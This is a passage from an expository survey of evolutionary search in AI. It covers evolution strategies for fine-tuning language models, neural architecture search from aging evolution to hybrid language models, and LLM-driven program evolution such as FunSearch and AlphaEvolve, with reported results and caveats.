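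When Hoy and colleagues used evolution strategies to train on the four tasks in sequence, 300 rounds per task badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, while 100 rounds did much less harm. Even with 100 rounds, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while under GRPO it rose slightly to 78.3%. In a repeat with a Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as training moved on to the other tasks, while GRPO caused no loss. However, the ability to follow instructions improved a little under evolution strategies and declined a little under GRPO.

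Hoy and colleagues trace both the large weight changes and the forgetting to a random walk. In any direction that makes no difference to the score, the update is pure noise, and the noise accumulates. If nearly all directions are like that, the distance from the start after T rounds should be close to

α√(Td/N)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights), the formula gives a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.8 by the end. The formula does not depend on the task, so nearly all the distance is drift that the task did not require. Drift that is harmless for Countdown can still damage general knowledge if it goes far enough. A larger population or fewer rounds would reduce the drift, but a larger population requires more computation and fewer rounds may reduce accuracy.

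### EGGROLL and populations of a million

Large populations used to require a lot of computation because every copy needed its own full set of noise. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, each copy needed almost 17 million random numbers. Sarkar and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, developed a method called EGGROLL that instead generates the noise as the product of two thin matrices. At rank one, which requires the least computation, the noise comes from two lists of 4,096 random numbers, or 8,192 in total, and each entry of the noise matrix is the product of one number from each list.

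The larger saving is in computation. All the copies share the same original weights, so a graphics processor can do the heavy multiplication for the whole population together, then add a quickly computed correction for each copy. For billion-parameter models with large populations, Sarkar and colleagues report that training became about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model. Each copy's noise is restricted to rank one, but the sum of this noise across a large population can change the weight matrix in any direction.

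To show what this makes possible, they trained a small language model from scratch with weights and calculations entirely in 8-bit integers. Ordinary gradient descent does not apply to such a model because integers cannot change by tiny amounts. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, where lower is better. A transformer of similar dimensions, trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of data per step, reached 3.58. The evolutionary run needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Both models were tiny, with six layers each, and developers commonly use more elaborate optimizers than plain gradient descent. The result demonstrates that evolution strategies can train a language model from random weights, but few developers would use this much computation if they could use gradients.

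Evolution strategies are better suited to fine-tuning. On Countdown, with the same hardware and running time, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO. RWKV-7 is a recurrent design that uses little memory per answer, and a single GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once under EGGROLL but only 64 under GRPO. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed similarly. The memory saving also let Sarkar and colleagues train a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model on hardware that lacked the memory for GRPO. The model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 7% to 33%.

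Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows. With d weights, a noise vector is about σ√d long. If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the network gets larger, this length shrinks to zero, and the score changes almost linearly over such a short distance, so the update depends only on the slope. If σ shrinks exactly as fast as 1/√d, some effects of the curve's shape remain, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit. Under somewhat stricter conditions, the average update also converges to the gradient with rank-one noise.

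The theorem describes the average over infinitely many copies, and a real population can be far from that average. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated the error for a finite population of N copies. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, where the objective is locally linear, the squared error is about 17 million/N times the squared length of the gradient. Even with a million copies, the error is about four times as long as the gradient. Little of this error comes from using rank-one noise, which adds only 0.098% to the squared error of full-rank noise.

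Kaya and Hashemi proved that the average low-rank update equals the gradient exactly when the score is a quadratic function of the weights, but also built an artificial example in which rank-one noise drives the weights away from a true optimum. No such drift appeared in real networks. In small blocks of a Qwen3 model, with 8,192 noise directions for 256 weights, the estimated update had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank tested (1 is a perfect match). The size of the noise affected results far more than its rank.

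The released version of EGGROLL scores each noise direction twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi instead scored each direction once and compared the result with the average of the other copies. In the same running time, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.9% for the released version. Such a large gain from a simple change suggests that earlier comparisons with GRPO may have used versions of evolution strategies that could be much improved.

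### Guessing once and voting

If almost all directions are harmless and many are useful, a search might not need repeated rounds. Gan and Isola tested this in *Neural Thickets* (2026) with a procedure called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a pretrained model, scores them on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on each new question. No copy descends from another, so this is repeated sampling with one round of selection.

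With equal training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On a cluster of 200 processors, it brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes. Gan and Isola attribute these results to the region around the pretrained weights, which they describe as a thicket of specialists. In larger Qwen2.5 models, a larger share of random weight changes improved performance on a given task, and changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others. RandOpt failed completely without pretraining, and it did not improve the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2.

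Gan and Isola caution that a large part of the gain on GSM8K came from fixing the format of answers that were already right. In a 3-billion-parameter model, format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy and newly solved problems for 12.3. Voting also accounted for much of the performance. The single best copy performed substantially worse than a vote among 50 copies, and models trained by PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies improved to around 79% on Countdown when their answers were also chosen by a vote over 50 samples.

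Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and tested whether they depended on changing the weights. They left the weights alone and added a fixed random bias to each copy's output scores, which made the copy slightly more likely to produce some words and less likely to produce others. Selection and voting worked as before. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of copies and 80.7% with five times as many. At larger matched budgets, most differences between the two approaches were too small to distinguish from chance.

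Randomly sampling answers from the unchanged model and taking a vote, with no selection, reached 77.7% on the same problems. For a strong model, varied answers and voting therefore account for most of the improvement. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too unreliable to vote on. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, voting alone peaked at 34.3%, while the selected noisy copies reached 37.4%. RandOpt's success is no longer good evidence that useful specialists exist near the pretrained weights, though Dufour and colleagues do not rule them out, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters.

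### Whether a gradient estimate is still selection

Each round of an evolution strategy copies the network's weights, alters the copies and scores them, so the method meets the narrower definition of evolutionary search, which GRPO does not meet. The next parent is a combination of all the copies rather than any one of them. Copies with below-average scores count negatively in this combination, which the evaluator may not have scored.

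Dailey and colleagues found that the parent can improve even when every copy scores worse. In the one-weight example, with x at 2.9, close to the peak at 3, the same four noise values produce copies that score −0.81, −1.21, −0.16 and −0.36, all worse than the parent's −0.01. But the copies on the left scored worse on average than those on the right, so the estimate is +0.125, which still points toward the peak. A rule that kept the best candidate would have kept the parent and made no progress.

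The same thing happened in real training. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was learning Sudoku, a sizable share of its noisy copies outscored it at first. Later almost none did, but the model kept improving. With noise four to ten times smaller, more copies outscored the model, but it learned much less because random variation in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions.

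Dailey and colleagues also tried a rule closer to ordinary selection, which moved the weights a short distance along the best of 30 noise directions. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average, which combines information from good and bad directions. They regard the weighted-average method as a new kind of optimization, distinct from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods. In their mathematical model, however, all of the expected improvement comes from the part of the update that lies along the gradient.

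The method raises the average score of many slightly altered copies of the network, so it does more than approximate a gradient: it favors weights that still do well after small changes. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained this way tolerated random changes to their weights better than networks trained with ordinary gradient estimates. They suggest that this also explains why their test of brevity produced no nonsense answers, since a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights does little for the average.

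Evolution strategies use an evolutionary procedure, but their effect is close to that of gradient descent. Developers choose them to save memory, to spread work over many machines, or to train when the model or reward has no usable derivatives. A developer who could get exact gradients with the same computing resources would usually have little reason to score noisy copies, so the method's success is weak evidence about whether very capable designers would need selection among variants.

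Selection is more prominent in CMA-ES, a standard evolution strategy for problems with few variables. In each round, it ranks the candidates and moves toward a weighted average of the better ones. It also learns which variables to change together by keeping a table of how every variable relates to every other. For 100 variables the table has 5,050 distinct entries, but for 7 billion weights it would have more than 10¹⁹. Researchers have therefore applied CMA-ES to small parts of language models, such as a final layer with 325 weights. CMA-ES also suits model merging, which combines the weights of existing networks into a new one, because a merging recipe can be a short list of numbers that set how much of each layer comes from each parent network. Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used evolutionary search to find such recipes, which is a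 form of crossover between finished models.

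## Neural architecture search

The methods described so far keep a network's layout fixed and change its weights or training settings. Neural architecture search looks for the layout, meaning the operations a network performs, their order, and how they connect. In the late 2010s it was one of the best-known and most expensive uses of evolutionary search in AI. Interest then fell, but the method has since returned in narrower roles, such as helping to design language models that run quickly.

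### Space, method and estimate

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide the search into three parts. The search space is the set of layouts the search can reach. The search method determines which of them to try. The evaluation method estimates how good each one is, preferably without training it in full.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues built image classifiers by stacking copies of two small blocks, called cells, so the search only had to design the cells. They chose the number of cells and their width by hand. Each cell has five steps. A step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each (such as a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image) and adds the outputs. Even this restricted space contains about 3 × 10²⁹ pairs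 of cells, counting duplicates.

To estimate quality, they trained a small version of each network for 25 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. They enlarged only the best designs and trained those for 600 passes. Weight sharing takes less computation. It trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, then scores each candidate with the weights it has in that network. Li and Talwalkar estimate that such shortcuts take between a tenth and a thousandth of the computation of full training, but the scores are less accurate.

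### Aging evolution

The search method that Real and colleagues used at Google is now usually called aging or regularized evolution:

1. Train and score 100 random architectures.
2. Draw 25 from the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, either connecting a step to a different earlier result or swapping one operation for another. One time in twenty, change nothing.
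4. Train the child from scratch and score it.
5. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest member, however good it is.
6. Repeat until the search has trained 20,000 architectures, and return the best it ever found.

The fifth step is unusual because it removes the oldest architecture, whereas the standard version removes the worst one in the sample. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score by luck. In the standard version, it can then stay in the population for the whole search and keep producing children. Under aging, every architecture is removed after 100 rounds. The best one in the population has about a 22% chance of being sampled each round, so it has roughly 22 children before it is removed. Those children train from scratch, so a design lasts only if it trains well repeatedly. If the parent was merely lucky, most of its children score worse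 and the line dies out.

Aging usually beat the standard version in small experiments. Real and colleagues present the explanation about luck as a conjecture, though it also held up on an artificial problem where noise was the only difficulty.

### Searching with a controller or a gradient

The boom in neural architecture search began with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which trained a recurrent network, the controller, to write a network's layout as a list of choices, such as the height of a filter or the number of filters in a layer. The system built and trained the network described by the list and used its accuracy as the controller's reward. Like GRPO, this method is not evolutionary in the narrower sense, because no layout is the parent of another.

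Real and colleagues ran aging evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the same space. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and finished with similar accuracy. Evolution improved faster early on, and its networks needed less computation to run. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the best evolved network reached 82.8% accuracy. A network of similar size from an earlier reinforcement-learning search had reached 82.7%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison had reached 81.5%. An enlarged version of the evolved network set a record of 83.9%.

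*DARTS* (2018) replaced both methods with gradient descent. Where a layout needs one operation out of several, DARTS uses all of them and mixes their outputs in proportions set by adjustable scores. If three operations have scores of 1, 0 and 0, the proportions are 58%, 21% and 21%. The proportions change smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. As *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) describes it, the method alternates between a step on the network's weights, using training data, and a step on the scores, using validation data. At the end, it keeps only the operation with the highest score in each place. The search trains one network instead of thousands, but the final network differs from the optimized mixture and can perform much worse.

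### Why enthusiasm fell

Early searches required a lot of computation. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks for their image experiment, 800 at a time. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), their search used 800 GPUs for two weeks. Each search by Real and colleagues took about seven days on 450 GPUs. Weight sharing and DARTS greatly reduced the computation needed, but it remained unclear whether sophisticated search methods were worth using.

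Li and Talwalkar tested a simple random search that drew network layouts at random, trained them briefly and continued only with the promising ones. On CIFAR-10 it reached an error of 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS, a leading reinforcement-learning method with shared weights. The two were also nearly equal on a language task. DARTS did better than this random search for about the same computation, but when Li and Talwalkar added weight sharing, random search set a record on the language task and roughly matched DARTS on images. They also examined 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best network found, apparently from a single search.

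Later results support their doubts. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists test accuracies on NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark small enough that its best architecture is known. Evolution, reinforcement learning and random search each tried 500 architectures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best architecture in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |
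| Aging evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| DrNAS, a later gradient method | 94.36% | 73.51% | 46.34% |

Evolutionary search beat random search by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, less than the typical variation between runs. Random search did this well partly because people had already filled the search space with reasonable designs. The original DARTS failed badly here, but a later version of the same idea found nearly the best architecture available.

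The Transformer probably reduced interest in architecture search further. Researchers at Google designed it by hand in 2017, and it came to dominate language modeling and then much of AI. Developers could reliably improve it by adding parameters and data, so they had less reason to spend heavily on searching for a different architecture. Training thousands of candidates also becomes impractical when each one is a large language model.

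### Hybrid language models

Architecture search has become useful again because hybrid models combine two kinds of layer, and it is hard to predict which arrangement will work best. The Transformer's attention layers compare each word with all the earlier ones, so they become slow and use a lot of memory on long texts. Newer operations such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, which makes them faster but worse at recalling details.

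NVIDIA used aging evolution to choose the arrangement for a family of small models, which Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Flash*, describe. The researchers first trained models with each of several operations, alone and in pairs, and kept three: attention, Mamba2 and DeltaNet. They also fixed a template with three stages, each of which repeats one type of block. A mutation could change:

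- one operation in a block;
- the ratio between a block's two operations;
- the number of feed-forward layers after each operation, from zero to two;
- the number of blocks in the stages.

The program then gave each candidate the largest of seven widths that met a target speed. It estimated speed from a table of earlier measurements instead of timing every new model. To estimate quality, it trained the candidate on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a tenth of the amount used for the full comparisons, and measured its perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Across several architectures, the rankings after short and full training had a correlation of 0.888. That figure may overstate how reliable short training is for comparing good architectures, since telling good architectures from poor ones is easier than ranking several good ones.

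Even with the shortcut, each candidate took about two hours on 32 A100 GPUs, so a round of ten took about 640 GPU-hours. The arrangement the search found alternates Mamba2 with either DeltaNet or attention, with a feed-forward layer after each. When Fu and colleagues limited the number of parameters instead of the running time, the search produced a deeper network with more attention, which uses few parameters but is slow.

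The chosen design averaged 51.04% on commonsense tests, a modest gain over pure DeltaNet, the best design without a mixture, which averaged 50.38% at about the same speed. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from mixing operations and how much from selecting among mixtures. The released models outperformed their competitors by much larger margins. The 3-billion-parameter version was 2.0 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-3B and generated text 1.7 times as fast, but new training techniques and different data also contributed to that result.

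Another way to save computation is to start with a model that has already been trained. Jet-Nemotron, a family of hybrid models from 2025, was developed this way, using a method called PostNAS. *DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search stages alone still used 200 billion tokens.

DASH searches with much less compute by replacing trial and selection with gradient descent. Chen and colleagues started from a 36-layer Qwen2.5 model and let each layer except the first use full attention, attention limited to the last 512 tokens, or a linear operation related to DeltaNet. That allows about 5 × 10¹⁶ arrangements. As in DARTS, each layer begins as a mixture of its options. The ordinary weights stay frozen, so the search adjusts only three scores per layer. Gradient descent keeps the hybrid's predictions close to the original model's while penalizing compute-heavy attention,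 and each mixture gradually shifts toward a single option.

A DASH search takes 12.3 million tokens and about 20 minutes on one GPU. Preparing the linear operations and training the final model take another 700 million tokens. On RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, DASH beat every earlier rule for choosing layers, with the largest gain at the smallest attention budget (73.6 against 70.8). It also scored higher than the released Jet-Nemotron models at its two larger attention budgets, although Chen and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

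DASH uses a better-informed method for a job that evolutionary search could have done. This works because each layer has a few fixed options and a trained model already exists to imitate. The Nemotron-Flash search also changed the number and width of the blocks and trained every candidate from scratch, so a smooth mixture would have been harder to construct.

### Language models as architects

A language model can write the code for an architecture, so the search doesn't need a fixed list of operations. The best-known attempt is ASI-ARCH (July 2025). *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for improvements on DeltaNet. In each round, the system picks a parent from its ten best designs and shows a language model that design, four others from the top 50 and relevant notes from about 100 research papers. The model proposes a change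 and writes the code. Other agents fix errors, train the network and analyze the results. The score combines training loss, benchmark accuracy and a rating of the design by another language model. Program evolution with language models uses the same kind of loop.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, using about 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The researchers retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and reported 105 as state of the art.

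The 105 architectures were "state of the art" only in the sense that they beat human-designed baselines in the developers' own tests. Their margins over Gated DeltaNet, the stronger baseline, ranged from 0.27 to 2.48 points, and some of the 105 share a name and have similar designs. Results from the small networks also did not reliably predict results from the larger ones. The architecture with the best benchmark score at 20 million parameters was unremarkable at 340 million, and the one with the best score at 340 million had been only 0.43 points above Gated DeltaNet at the smaller size.

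The researchers trained five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters. The best averaged 52.01% over 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2. On the six tests not used in the search, the finalists' average lead over DeltaNet shrank to 0.29 points, and one finalist scored below DeltaNet. A single test can shift these averages substantially. For example, Gated DeltaNet finished below plain DeltaNet largely because of one poor score. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

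Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated a shorter version of the search twice with a different language model, and the final scores were within 4% of each other. This is good evidence that the procedure works consistently, but an independent group would need to train the winning architectures at larger scale to show that they are worth adopting. Few of the system's ideas were original. A language model attributed 52% of the ideas to the research papers and 38% to the system's own earlier experiments, and classified the other 10% as original. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments rose to 45% and the share of original ideas fell to 7%.

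In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) separate the language model's contribution from the search's. Their system, AgentNAS, works in three phases. First, a language model proposes architectures and revises its ideas as results come in, for up to 160 trials. Next, it divides its best design into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each, which allows up to about 10¹⁸ combinations. Finally, aging evolution searches those combinations for up to another 160 trials.

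The full system beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, and the language model's design alone did so on 10. Jeong and colleagues then repeated six tasks ten times each. The table gives the average test error in percent, except for Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem, where it is the relative error multiplied by 1,000.

| Task | Language model's design | After evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|
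| Spherical | 47.42 | 45.21 |
| Chesseract | 36.59 | 34.59 |
| CIFARTile | 10.34 | 9.09 |
| NinaPro | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| Language | 1.64 | 2.10 |
| Darcy Flow | 5.73 | 6.57 |

The search produced statistically significant improvements on the first three tasks and did not help on the others. It also used twice as many trials in total. With equal budgets, however, switching to the search once the language model stopped improving worked better on several tasks than asking the model for more designs. Random search in the same space did about as well as evolution, with each doing better on three tasks. These results therefore support testing combinations systematically, but not inheritance in particular.

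### Dividing the work

Nemotron-Flash and AgentNAS both use knowledge of the field to narrow the options, then a simple algorithm to test how they combine. For Nemotron-Flash, a team of NVIDIA researchers narrowed the options and also extended the resulting pattern by hand to make the larger model. In AgentNAS, a language model narrows them. The search can only be as good as the options it receives. On Darcy Flow, all of Claude Sonnet's alternatives for the main layers used the same central operation, and the search achieved nothing. Claude Opus included a simpler version of that operation, and the search selected it. Weaker models sometimes failed to produce a usable set of options.

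Yoshimura and colleagues divide the work differently, letting an algorithm choose the type of change and its general direction and using a language model only to fill in the details. In their tests on a set of photographs, accuracy was 33.5% when the language model planned every change and 36.2% when the algorithm did most of the planning. Further improvements to the algorithm raised accuracy to 40.8%. But the language model had only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one might plan better.

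In *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026), language models write complete architectures with no starting design or list of options, and the algorithm only decides which line of descent to continue. It judges a design by the best of its descendants as well as by its own score, because a mediocre design can lead to excellent ones. On CIFAR-10, this method worked better than asking the models for new designs directly or always continuing from the best recent one.

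All of these systems still use selection because the parts of a network interact. Chen and colleagues note that the layers that look best individually may not form the best network. An expert can often say which operations are promising, but usually has to train a combination of them to learn how well it works. Gradient descent can sometimes do this testing with less compute, as in DASH. A designer who could predict the interactions would need less testing of any kind.

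## Evolving programs with language models

In ASI-ARCH and EvoTreeNAD, language models wrote the code for neural networks, basing new designs on earlier ones that trained well. The same approach can improve any program that a computer can score, such as a job scheduler, a rule for packing boxes or part of the software that trains a language model. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

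### From random edits to written ones

Genetic programming has evolved programs since the early 1990s, but its random edits work poorly on ordinary code. Even a tiny edit often breaks a program, unlike a tiny change to a network's weights, which usually has a small effect. Researchers therefore had to choose a set of functions and permitted changes for each new problem.

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) used a language model, rather than random mutation, to edit programs. The model was small, with 300 million parameters, and was trained on changes programmers had made to code on GitHub. One test used a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers introduced up to five bugs, four wrong variable names and a wrong divisor, and tested whether a single edit could fix them all. The success rate of random mutation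 fell exponentially with the number of bugs. None of 100,000 random edits fixed all five, but the model's edits sometimes did.

Language models have an advantage over random mutation when a program needs several related changes at once. If a random edit had one chance in 100 of repairing each bug, it would have one chance in 10 billion of repairing five together. A model that has learned how programmers fix misnamed variables can fix several in the same edit.

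Lehman and colleagues then evolved Python programs that describe walking robots made of masses and springs. The model had not seen such robots in training. Each run started from one crude handwritten design and tested about a million edits. Together, the runs produced hundreds of thousands of working robots. After the researchers trained the model further on the edits the search had accepted, later runs did much better.

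DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), applied the approach to open mathematical problems. The researchers wrote most of each program by hand and evolved only one short function. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse labeled version 0 and the better labeled version 1, and the model wrote version 2.

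One of the problems is to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three on a line. The points come from an n-dimensional grid whose coordinates can each be 0, 1 or 2, and lines that wrap around the edges count. FunSearch evolves only the function that gives each point a priority. Fixed code then adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, this produced a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, although only four of 140 runs found it. The results took about a million samples from the language model.

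People also contributed during the search. One related problem was to improve a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. An evolved program raised this bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The exact value is still unknown, and the best known upper bound is 2.756.

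FunSearch also improved a practical rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The common "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. On one set of 5,000-item problems, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.68% more. The evolved rules generally chose the fullest bin only when the item would fill it almost completely, which avoided small gaps that no later item could use.

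### AlphaEvolve's loop

FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python at a time, and larger language models did not improve its results. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that evolves files of several hundred lines in any programming language and benefits from stronger models. It needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. One round works as follows:

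1. Before the search, the user marks the blocks of code that may change, and supplies an evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
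4. A language model proposes edits. Each edit quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the lines that should replace them.
5. The system applies the edits to the parent and runs the evaluator on the resulting child.
6. The child goes into the database with its scores, and the next round begins.

In the original version of AlphaEvolve, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Many rounds run at the same time, so a slow test in one round does not delay the others.

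The evaluator can test new programs in stages, starting with small, easy tests and giving harder ones only to programs that do well. Suppose a full test takes ten hours and a quick one takes six minutes. If nine in ten programs fail the quick test, the average testing time is 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.1 hours per program, instead of ten. Novikov and colleagues report that the search needs so few candidates that it can spend about 100 hours of computing on each.

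Users also choose whether the program constructs an answer directly or searches for one within a fixed time limit. In the second case, evolution improves the search method, and ordinary numerical optimization inside the program may do most of the searching. Population-based training has a similar structure, with gradient descent in the inner loop and selection in the outer loop.

### Keeping different programs alive

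To avoid premature convergence, AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from two older methods, islands and MAP-Elites.

FunSearch divides its programs into islands, which are separate populations that evolve independently. All islands start with the same program, and each prompt uses programs from only one island. Every four hours, the system ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half, and restarts each emptied island with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. This prevents a lineage that has stopped improving from filling the whole database and gives promising lineages more time to develop.

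MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features that the user chooses, and keeps only the best program in each cell. Suppose the features are length and running time, and the evaluator scores solutions out of 100. Partway through a search, the grid might look like this:

| Program length | Under 1 second | 1 to 10 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 61 | 70 | empty |
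| 50 to 200 lines | 58 | 74 | 82 |
| Over 200 lines | empty | 77 | 90 |

A new program with 40 lines runs in half a second and scores 64. It replaces the program in its cell, which scored 61, even though five others in the grid score higher. Another new program has 120 lines, takes five seconds and scores 73. The system discards it because the program already in that cell scored 74. A third has 30 lines, takes 15 seconds and scores only 40, but the system keeps it because its cell was empty.

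The search then picks a filled cell at random and edits the program in it. If the search had kept only the four highest-scoring programs, with scores of 90, 82, 77 and 74, it would have lost every short program and every program that runs in under a second. One of the lost programs might contain an idea that later improves the slow program that scored 90. Lehman and colleagues divided the robot's height, width and mass into 12 ranges each, which gives a grid of 1,728 cells, and most of their runs filled nearly all of them.

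### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

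The search evolved a program that looks for multiplication methods, rather than the methods themselves. It started with a standard gradient-based program and improved it over 15 successive edits. These edits changed the optimizer, the starting values and the loss function, and added random noise to help the program explore. Programs evolved this way lowered the best known number of scalar multiplications for 14 matrix sizes. For example, the number needed to multiply a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix fell from 66 to 63.

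MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* qualifies the record. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced the count to 46 in 1970. But both methods assume that ab = ba, which is not generally true of matrices, so they cannot treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 matrix of blocks and use the same method to multiply the blocks. AlphaEvolve's method can be used this way because it does not need that assumption. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, applying it at six successive levels takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

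That saving has little practical use so far. Before any simplification, the new method needs 1,264 additions where Strassen's needs 318, and software usually runs fastest with the school method because it uses memory efficiently. For very large matrices, theorists already knew methods that need far fewer multiplications. The number of multiplications grows as the matrix size to the power 2.37 under the best of these, compared with 2.79 under AlphaEvolve's method and 2.81 under Strassen's.

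*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) improved on AlphaEvolve's method by transforming it into one that uses only rational numbers. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists two variants from 2026, one with fewer total operations and one with more accurate results. When Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed the problem as unsolved, nobody had matched 47 multiplications outside the special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

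### Data centers, kernels and chips

Google's results are easier to value in money, but they all come from the company itself. The most valuable may be a rule for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take more work, even if half its processors are idle. The scheduler needs a score for each machine that could take a job. If c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, the evolved rule is

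score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job would use half the free processors and half the free memory of machine A. Its score there is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B, the job would use half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, so its score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The scheduler picks A because B would be left with plenty of memory but too few processors to use it.

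Novikov and colleagues compared this rule with Google's existing one, first in a simulator with past workloads, then on recent data not used in the search, and then across all of Google's data centers. The new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

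AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel, or low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The search evolved the rule for dividing large matrices into blocks that suit the chip. It used half of the matrix sizes collected from users, and the other half were kept for testing. With the evolved rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with a rule designed by experts, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of the training time. According to the paper, days of computing replaced several months of engineering work, but according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), they replaced weeks of it.

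AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for the attention operation by 32%. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but design software used later in the process independently found the same unnecessary bits.

### Removing parts of the system

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing one part at a time and averaging three runs. They used two tasks, finding matrix methods and improving kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping.

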